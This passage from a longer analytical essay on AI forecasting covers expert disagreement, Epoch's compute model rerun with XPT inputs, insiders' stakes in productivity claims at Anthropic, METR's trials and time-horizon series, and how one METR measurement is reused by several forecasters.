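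These are different events, so different answers are reasonable. But the superforecasters also gave only a 3% chance of growth of that kind by 2100, even though that period includes every year before 2070. About 26% of them thought AI that could replace human labour was at least 50% likely by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, by the end of 2072. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent. A modeller who takes one number from such a pool is using an estimate that depends partly on the question asked.

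### Disagreement inside a pool

Experts' answers usually differ too much for shared training and shared reading to have made them all think alike. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it a probability of 81% or more, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, METR's pilot survey asked whether AI progress could compress six years of advances into two, and the median answer was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among superforecasters.

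This is good evidence against simple conformity, but weaker evidence about accuracy than it seems. Suppose a group's shared error on a date is typically ten years. If the members also scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of ten years, ρ is 0.5 and even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to only two independent experts. If they scatter by 30 years, ρ falls to 0.1 and the limit rises to ten. A large group's average is off by about ten years in both cases. The effective number of experts is higher in the second case only because individual experts are much less accurate, which leaves more error for averaging to remove.

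Discussion can narrow the spread of forecasts without making their average more accurate. XPT participants worked in teams, and during the tournament the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%. They may have learned from one another or drifted towards a common view, and the final numbers are consistent with either explanation. The standard deviation among the AI specialists rose by 35%, but there were only nine of them, so one person could have caused much of the change.

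Disagreement was more persistent between the two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues assembled. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, although each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They had largely agreed from the start on one important matter, with the skeptics giving a 90% chance and the concerned group 88% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Because the organisers chose the groups for their opposing views on risk, this agreement is stronger evidence than the same agreement among 22 people referred by one network.

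Participants in both groups reported that learning their peers had changed their minds would be one highly informative reason to change their own. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than because they want to fit in. Kokotajlo's partial deference to Lifland on coding uplift was a small example of this kind of peer influence.

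### Putting one group's inputs into another group's model

The most direct way to test how much the choice of experts affects a forecast is to rerun the forecasting model with inputs from different people. Hadshar did this with the Direct Approach, a model the research institute Epoch released in interactive form in 2023.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes Epoch's model, in which AI counts as transformative once it can automate science. Epoch assumes a system is as good as a human scientist once a reader can't tell its scientific writing from a scientist's. Epoch starts from a scaling law, a measured relationship between the computing power used to train a language model and how well the model predicts text. From this it calculates how much text an ideal reader would need to tell that a machine wrote it. Human readers need more, so Epoch multiplies that length by a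 "slowdown factor". If an ideal reader needed 25 pages and the factor were 10, a human would need 250. Epoch counts the system as transformative when the length a human would need passes a chosen threshold, about the length of a scientific paper.

That gives a range for the computing power required. Epoch then projects how fast better algorithms will reduce the requirement, how fast spending on training will grow, and how much computing power each dollar will buy. The forecast date is when developers can afford the required computing power.

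Hadshar replaced three inputs with values inferred from XPT forecasts and left the rest as Epoch had set them.

| | Epoch's defaults | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
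| Model's median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' ranges for growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency lie entirely below Epoch's, and small yearly differences compound. At the bottom of Epoch's ranges, spending grows 19-fold over ten years and algorithmic efficiency 126-fold, for a combined factor of about 2,350. At the top of the superforecasters' ranges, the two factors are 2.8 and 100, for a combined factor of about 280.

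Some of this difference comes from the questions. To infer algorithmic progress, Hadshar used a question about how efficiently developers could train an image classifier compared with AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system. The record that forecasters consulted showed a 44-fold gain over seven years, or 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Someone who extended that trend would have ended up near the bottom of Epoch's range, because Epoch used a newer computer vision study with a rate of 0.4. Some XPT forecasters went even lower after noticing that nobody had been submitting new results to the public record. They were predicting what the record would show, which can stay the same while algorithms improve.

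The ranges also measure slightly different things. Epoch gives 80% intervals, while Hadshar built the XPT ranges from forecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles. The XPT spending figures are averages over 2024 to 2050, so they may already include the later slowdown that Epoch's model imposes separately by capping spending.

Replacing three of the model's inputs with superforecasters' estimates lowered its probability of transformative AI by 2070 from 76% to 53%, still far above the 3.75% that superforecasters gave when asked directly. Both runs used Epoch's scaling law, slowdown factor, threshold and hardware projections, so any error in these pushed both results in the same direction. A reader who saw only the 76% and the 53% could easily mistake them for broadly similar conclusions reached separately by two very different groups.

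Part of the remaining gap, though, comes from the direct question's stricter definition, which required 15% economic growth. AI could match human scientists without the economy growing that fast. The follow-up question about AI that can replace human labour is probably a fairer comparison. Superforecasters put the probability of such AI by 2070 at 13% and the experts put it at 25%, which leaves a gap of 40 points in each group.

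Two explanations for the rest seem plausible. The model may leave out obstacles that forecasters had in mind, such as the tasks that remain hard after a machine can write a convincing scientific paper. Or the forecasters' direct answers may have been poor, because estimating next year's spending is easier than estimating the date of an unprecedented transformation, and a model at least combines its inputs consistently. The inconsistent answers in the follow-up survey somewhat support the second explanation.

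Hadshar repeated the exercise with an older model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who estimated the computing power needed for transformative AI from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. With the superforecasters' inputs, that model gave 35% by 2070. Changing the model but keeping the same people's inputs therefore moved the forecast by 18 points, not much less than the 23 points from changing the people in Epoch's model. Both models assume that transformative AI arrives roughly when developers can afford enough computing power, and using other people's inputs can't test that assumption.

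The XPT pool also had some ties to the people around these models. Its teams cited Cotra's report and forecasts by Holden Karnofsky, who later commented on the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. Some of the higher forecasts of spending explicitly followed Cotra. But the superforecasters mostly reached conclusions far from hers, so they hadn't simply adopted her view.

Some of their short-term forecasts were also wrong. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimated that the largest run in 2023 had already cost $60 million. One team had argued that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, and others expected technology companies to cut spending. Hadshar found it striking that some XPT forecasts were already inaccurate in 2023, even though they were made later than Cotra's and were for an earlier date.

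Hadshar judged the forecasts of 2024 spending against estimates from Epoch, whose own forecasts were among those being judged, and Epoch's inputs drew on research that appeared after the tournament closed. A miss on 2024 spending also doesn't settle what will happen by 2070. Still, the superforecasters' distance from the field didn't make them more accurate here. The XPT's experts, about two-thirds of whom specialised in AI or existential risk, forecast $60 million.

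## Informants who have a stake in the answer

The superforecasters who underestimated training costs were guessing from outside the industry. The people who knew the figures worked for the companies training the models, and those companies benefit when investors and customers expect fast progress. Forecasters need insiders' information, so they have to decide how much to trust it.

### Stakes and biases

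An informant has a stake if they could gain or lose something, such as share value, a grant or their reputation, depending on what other people believe. A bias is a tendency to err in one direction. An informant can have either without the other. An engineer with shares in her employer may forecast its progress accurately, and people with nothing to gain often misjudge how long their own work will take. Members of a group can also be biased without sharing the same bias, if some err towards early dates and others towards late ones.

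Take n informants with the same bias b, whose answers also scatter independently with a standard deviation of σ. The mean squared error of their average, meaning the average of its squared error over many repetitions, is

b² + σ²/n

Suppose a company's staff expect a milestone two years too early on average, and their individual answers have a standard deviation of three years. One informant has a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of √(4 + 9), or 3.6 years. With 100 informants, the second term shrinks to 0.09, so a survey's standard error would be 0.3 years, but the typical error of the average would still be √4.09, or about 2 years. If half of the 100 were biased two years early and the other half two years late, the average would be accurate to about 0.3 years, although each person would be as biased as before.

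The average of three unbiased outsiders whose answers also scatter by three years would have a typical error of 1.7 years, which is smaller than that of the 100 insiders. But outsiders usually know less. If their answers scattered by ten years, it would take 25 of them to match the insiders, and if they shared a three-year bias of their own, no number of them would match the insiders.

### What insiders tell forecasters

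Anthropic regularly asks its staff how much its AI model, Claude, helps them. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported that, on average, they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it (Anthropic, 2025). Staff who used the most capable internal model in October 2026 rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

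| When | Staff's average rating of their productivity with AI (1 = no help) |
|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 1.2 |
| August 2025 | 1.5 |
| April 2026 | 4 |
| Mid-2026, with Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 |
| October 2026, with an unreleased model | about 12 |

Between August 2025 and October 2026, uplift minus one rose from 0.5 to 11, doubling about every three months. This doubling time is rough because the questions and respondents changed over the period. The trend may still be more reliable than the level, because if staff always overstate their gain by the same factor, that factor does not affect the growth rate.

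The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value for coding uplift. If a modeller treated the October poll as a measure of that uplift and started Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolation at 12, the Automated Coder would arrive in about February 2027, some 15 months earlier than with Kokotajlo's starting value of 2.

Outside analysts use these staff surveys too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, draws on one in which one of 18 researchers thought that Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. That is 6%, but with a sample this small, sampling error alone means the true share of Anthropic's researchers could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 27%. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there gave little evidence about the overall risk. It objected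 to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Insiders also pass on information that nobody publishes. When Kokotajlo released his December 2025 forecast, he mentioned private information that pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates. Other considerations outweighed it, and his median for the Automated Coder was 2030, a year later than his model's. Readers can't check such information or find out whether another forecaster heard it from the same person, in which case the two forecasts would not be independent.

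Kokotajlo also expected to learn more within a few months and then move his dates earlier. A forecaster who expects that should normally move them immediately, unless a small move to an earlier date is likely but a large move to a later date is possible, so that the two balance on average.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR tested developers' judgement of their own productivity in a randomised trial in early 2025. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to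 39%.

The participants were rating tools that other companies sold, so their employer's share price can't explain why they were wrong by almost 40 percentage points on average. Anthropic's staff could therefore overrate Claude for reasons unrelated to their stake in the company.

In its own report, Anthropic argues that AI slowed the developers in METR's trial on the kinds of task that Anthropic's staff prefer to do themselves, such as those that depend on unwritten knowledge of a large codebase. It also points out that the number of accepted code changes per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineers adopted the coding tool Claude Code. This is better evidence than a self-rating because it comes from a log. But it measures the amount of work, not its value, and staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work.

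The tools in the trial are now long out of date, so it is mainly useful as evidence about self-assessment. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

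METR believes the true gain was larger, partly because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore also had a shared bias, towards underestimating the effect.

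Part of the gap between ratings and measurements comes from what people count as a gain. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week saves a lot of time, but the project may hardly benefit. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Even these figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

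METR found its respondents mainly through GitHub, universities and its own contacts. They reported a median speed-up of threefold, not far below the fourfold average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, even though Anthropic's staff had better models. The comparison is rough, because it sets a median against an average and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. But it suggests that working for the company that makes the product does little to raise people's estimates.

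### From faster staff to faster research

Forecasting models need the speed of the whole research effort. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic includes a figure for individuals, which is the staff's rating of 12, and one for the whole company, which comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines scores from many tests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

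The figures of 12 and 1.9 could both be right. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. With s at 12, a p of 52% gives an overall speed-up of 1.9. The rest of the work might include waiting for experiments to run or for colleagues to check code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

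A misjudgement like the one in the 2025 trial would be too small to explain the gap. Tasks there took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed, and dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves 8. Even within METR, staff disagree about how to convert faster coding into faster research. When METR researcher Thomas Kwa attempted the conversion using Anthropic's figures on code output, he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

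Anthropic also has a measure that doesn't require staff to rate themselves. For its R&D Automation Index, its own models use internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate how much of each task AI did. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch devised. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

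If the rating model is too generous, the error will affect every record. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is especially important because so much of the work lies close to it. With 90% of the work at AL3 or above, if one in ten AL3 tasks were wrongly rated AL4, the true share for "leads" would be 19% instead of 26%. But the February figure of 1% makes this less likely, because the same error rate then would have produced a higher figure if at least a tenth of the work was already at AL3. Leniency could explain much of the rise only if the later ratings were more lenient than the earlier ones. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics.

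The share of tasks that AI does also differs from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and changed nothing else, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic published separate estimates of its research pace in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5. METR estimated a higher figure, 1.9, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

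The index might exaggerate the acceleration, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also depended on Anthropic for data and interviews. It takes no payment for this work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An outside team can correct for a company's optimistic reading of its own data more easily than for data it never receives. Globaia notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusions about it.

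Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders cannot test them.

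### Statements against interest

People tend to believe a statement more readily when it hurts the speaker's own interests, which is reasonable under probability theory. Suppose a company's insiders, who benefit if others believe progress is fast, announce fast progress 90% of the time when it is fast and 60% of the time when it is slow. If fast and slow progress were equally likely beforehand, an announcement of fast progress raises its probability only to 60%. The insiders announce slow progress 10% of the time when progress is fast and 40% of the time when it is slow, so an announcement of slow progress raises its probability to 80%.

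To account for an informant's stake in the answer, a forecaster must know which answer the informant would prefer, and with AI companies that is often unclear. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, which gave it a reason to welcome evidence of fast progress. But fast progress can also bring regulation, or take a company past a limit in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR also thought the February risk report erred toward understatement, because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

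The survey of 18 researchers is similarly hard to interpret. Only one of them said that the model could replace an entry-level scientist. That result seems to go against the company's interest in selling the model, but it helps the company if it wants to show that its models are still below a danger threshold.

People who warn about AI can also have a stake in the answer. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, both urged a slower pace in September 2026. Slowing down could cost their companies money, but telling the public that a product is dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful. Jacob Coxon's warning is easier to interpret because he resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Giving up his job is good evidence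 that he believed what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

METR's result is a better example of a finding that went against the researchers' expectations. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers Kokotajlo had deferred to, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's team reported twice the historical pace after expecting much less, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result.

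### Forecasts, investment and benchmarks

Sarma and colleagues point out that evidence about AI's role in AI research comes largely from laboratory staff with an incentive to emphasise that role. The most informative records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the laboratories. They also warn that laboratories and forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

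Optimistic forecasts also attract money and talent, which may speed up development. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. Such a forecast can be accurate because people believed it. This influence also makes investment harder to use as evidence. The same review rates capital investment as a highly robust signal, on the grounds that investors risk their own money. If investors put in that money because they believed the laboratories' forecasts, a reader who treats the investment and the forecasts as separate evidence counts the same opinion twice.

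Forecasters often rely on benchmarks as an outside check on what companies claim, but companies sometimes fund the benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and the public learned of it only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Access to the answers doesn't prove that OpenAI used them to raise the score. But anyone who cited the score as independent confirmation of OpenAI's progress was relying on a test that OpenAI had funded, and every forecast that used the score was exposed to the same possible error.

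In a less ambiguous case, Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to a public ranking, but released a substantially different version to the public. Sarma and colleagues want developers and benchmark makers to disclose their financial ties more clearly. They disclose one of their own connections to the industry: models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their review.

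### How far to discount insiders

The premises of the argument for discounting insiders are that they gain if people expect fast progress, that this gain biases them, that they all share the bias, and that it outweighs whatever they know that others don't.

The first premise is only partly true, because the same company can want investors to think it is moving fast and regulators to think it is moving slowly. The second is plausible, but there is little evidence that the effect is large. The developers in METR's study misjudged their speed even though they had no stake in the tools, and technical workers in general rate their gains almost as highly as Anthropic's staff do. It would be a cleaner test to ask people inside and outside the companies the same questions. METR would like to repeat its survey at major AI companies. It also recommends asking managers and productivity researchers how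 valuable employees' work is, because they may be less biased than the employees.

The third premise is more convincing for productivity ratings than for forecasts. Staff at one company use the same tools and hear the same internal news, so they probably misjudge their productivity in the same direction. Their opinions about the future of AI differ more, as Coxon's resignation shows.

Even if the first three premises hold, the fourth does not follow. Suppose the 100 insiders in the earlier example have a bias of about two years, and a forecaster can estimate that bias with a standard error of one year. Subtracting the estimate cuts their typical error from 2 years to √(1 + 0.09), or 1.04 years. Matching that accuracy would take more than eight unbiased outsiders with the same scatter. Correcting insiders' answers is therefore often better than ignoring them, if the bias can be estimated.

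Outsiders have stakes too, although the comparison with them assumes otherwise. Safety groups may find it easier to raise money when danger seems close, a sceptic who has predicted a slowdown will look foolish if progress speeds up, and forecasters have published dates to defend. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its 2026 survey. They may have learned from METR's earlier trial to correct for overestimation, they may have corrected too much, or their work may differ from other people's. METR weakly favours the first explanation, which also suits it best because it is well known for showing that people overestimate AI's help.

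The November report gives some idea of how wrong each approach would have been. Anthropic had already claimed in *When AI builds itself* that delegating AI development to AI systems was speeding up its work. Forecasters who dismissed this as marketing would have missed an acceleration that METR later judged to be real, while those who took the staff's rating of 12 as the company's pace would have overestimated it about sixfold. Both conclusions assume that METR's figure of about 2 is right.

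## One estimate that reaches a conclusion by several routes

Forecasters who distrust a company's account of its own speed often turn to METR for an outside check. Because so many do this, one METR measurement can reach a reader through a forecasting model, a government report, a company essay and a news story. A reader who counts each appearance as separate evidence is reusing a single estimate.

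Suppose a post office weighs a parcel and prints "4 kg" on the label. A clerk copies the weight onto a customs form, and the sender copies it onto an invoice. All three documents agree, but only one weighing took place. The copying does no harm unless someone counts the documents as three separate weighings. If the scales are faulty, weighing the parcel on them again would repeat the error, but a different set of scales could expose it.

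Citing an estimate only repeats it, while replicating it means taking the measurement again. Replicating a measurement of AI progress adds more evidence when more of its components are new, including the test tasks, the people who time them and the method of analysis.

### Citations that lead to no data

The best-documented case of a reused claim comes from medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the belief that β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. He searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed the claim. He classified all 675 citations these papers made about it as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked his work on 17% of the papers.

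Only ten of the papers had original data directly relevant to the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those four probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten.

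Greenberg also counted citation paths. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. By 2007 the literature contained 220,553 paths supporting the claim, and 63% of all paths ran through a single review article that had no original data. Supportive citations had grown sevenfold since 1996 and supportive paths 777-fold, although all ten data papers were already out by 1996. Path counts exaggerate, because one new citation of a well-connected paper adds many paths. But they show how little evidence can lie behind a large literature. Three papers, for example, cited a study as confirming the claim when it had not found the protein in three of its five patients. Ten years later, those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive paths.

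The wording also became more certain. One of the original papers had suggested that certain deposits "may represent" an early stage of the disease, but a later paper cited it as stating that they come first. Greenberg didn't test the claim about β-amyloid experimentally, and he studied only that one claim, so his results can't show how common the pattern is.

In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) used the same method on two numbers, which makes their study closer to the case of a model parameter. Irrigation is said to produce 40% of the world's crops and account for 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. The researchers traced both figures through 3,693 documents and found that only about 1.5% of those cited as support contained original data. When they recalculated the shares from the available data sets and models,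 they got 18% to 50% for crops and 45% to 90% for water.

Some writers turned "40–45%" into 40%, and others did the same with "up to 40%". Writers also switched between water withdrawn and water consumed, which differ because much of the withdrawn water flows back. In about 9% of the citation paths, an uncertain statement became a definite one, and in about 8% the reverse happened. At least one model of the land surface uses the 70% as an input.

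### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely reused number in AI forecasting does have data behind it. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do them against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates how long it would take. AI systems then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

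p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR fits this curve separately for each AI system, then fits an exponential trend to the horizons by release date to get the doubling time.

The current version, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a human eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The model Claude Mythos Preview is already at that limit. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to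 55 hours.

METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task listed at eight hours could easily be a two-hour task. A handful of tasks can also change a model's overall result. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours on the full set but 7 hours 11 minutes on METR's private tasks. Most of the difference comes from a few public machine-learning optimisation tasks, on which the model did very well. METR saw no sign that the model had memorised them and suspects ordinary noise.

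The doubling time depends on the year the trend starts from. METR's data give 196 days (about 6.5 months) for the period since 2019, 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023 and 89 days (about 2.9 months) since 2024. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate.

In the previous version of the series, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, took the new version as confirmation that progress had sped up. However, 155 of the new version's 228 tasks came from the old one, and METR had re-measured models it had already tested, so the new result is closer to a repeat measurement than to independent confirmation. METR attributes the faster trend to a slightly different mix of task difficulty. It also points out that the old confidence interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give, so a result inside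 that interval is a weak test when so many tasks are the same.

### Where "about four months" comes from

At least three organisations have published doubling times of about four months. The AI Futures Project uses four months in Kokotajlo's version of its model and 4.5 months in Lifland's. It says it shortened both because of the faster trend in METR's new version, METR's results for the latest models, and further analysis of the existing METR data. Kokotajlo and Lifland are therefore using the same series. Their figures differ because Lifland gives slightly more weight to a partial return to the older, slower trend.

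The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares its own results on cyber tasks with a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes that figure to METR.

Anthropic's figure is harder to trace. It probably comes from METR's series, but the match isn't close enough to be certain. Anthropic writes that the length of tasks AI models can "reliably" complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. METR's original trend also had a doubling time of seven months, and Anthropic's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 matches METR's. But Anthropic gives an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while METR gives 60 minutes, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes that includes Anthropic's figure.

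If it does, the word "reliably" changes the figure's meaning, because METR's 12 hours refer to tasks the model completes half the time. For 80% success, METR's figure for the same model is only a little over an hour. Anthropic's sentence also omits METR's interval and the choice of starting year.

The series also reaches readers through other publications. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes it alongside other benchmarks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* lists METR's 2025 results among its reasons for changing a forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that extended METR's trend to about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and reconsiders it because METR had already put Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours.

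Some similar figures do come from new data. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute, which has its own set of cyber tasks, estimated in November 2025 that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and two later models did better than either trend predicted. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the result as a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

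| Source of the figure | Doubling time in months | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2023 | 4.3 | METR's tasks |
| AI Futures Project | 4 and 4.5 | METR's tasks |
| AISI's comparison figure for software engineering | 4.2 | METR's tasks |
| Anthropic | about 4 | probably METR's tasks |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 | AISI's own tasks |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 | its own tests with security experts |

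The first four rows contain one set of measurements. The last two add evidence, though less than two separate studies of the same thing would. They measure cyber skills, which may improve at a different pace from software engineering. Lyptus also adopted METR's method, so a fault in the method could distort both groups' results. AISI shares one of METR's difficulties. Help Net Security reports that the newest models succeed at nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

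### One correction and two revised forecasts

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50% only near the long end of the range, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR found that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

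The effect on the trend was probably small. If a series doubles six times in two years, its doubling time is four months. Lowering the last value by 20% and leaving the first unchanged removes 0.32 of a doubling, because 2^−0.32 is 0.8, and leaves 5.68 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. But the same change applies to everyone who uses the series. The AI Futures Project, AISI and Anthropic all published their figures after the correction. If METR had missed the mistake, all three figures could have been slightly too low without any error by those organisations, and comparing the figures would not have revealed the mistake.

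A bigger error of this kind may remain. METR credits its researcher Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in the estimated lengths could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. If the estimates made the newest models' horizons twice as long as they should be, one of the six doublings never happened and the true doubling time is 4.8 months. Such an error would affect the trend since 2019 much less, because that trend covers task lengths that differ by a factor of roughly 10,000.

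A month after the correction, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The correction alone would have pushed both dates slightly later, but the new version of METR's series and METR's results for new models supported earlier dates. The AI Futures Project doesn't mention the correction, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters calculated their doubling times before or after it.

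Two forecasters with different starting points both moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half. Both had read the same METR results, so their revisions don't independently confirm each other. The date depends strongly on the doubling time. In a comment on the forecast, the AI Futures Project notes that raising the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months in Kokotajlo's version moves the Automated Coder from June to October 2028. If the effect is roughly proportional, his change from 5.5 months to 4 would by itself account for about a year of his revision.

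The forecasters also had some evidence from other sources. They mention that Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and that some company researchers they respect still expect automated research sooner than they do. These sources have weaknesses of their own, but a mistake in METR's task timings would not affect them.

### Counting one measurement three times

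Suppose three reports each give a doubling time of four months with a standard error of one month. A reader who treats them as independent measurements would divide that error by √3 and get 0.58 months.

Now suppose that all three reports rely on one data set, and that the error they have in common has a standard error of 0.9 months. Variances add, so the part peculiar to each report has a variance of 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. It comes from choices such as the starting year. Averaging the reports shrinks only that part, and the standard error of the average is

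√(0.81 + 0.19/3) = 0.93

The errors in the three reports have a correlation of 0.81, which is the share of their variance that they have in common, so together the reports carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. The reader's 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 5.1 months, but it should run from 2.2 to 5.8.

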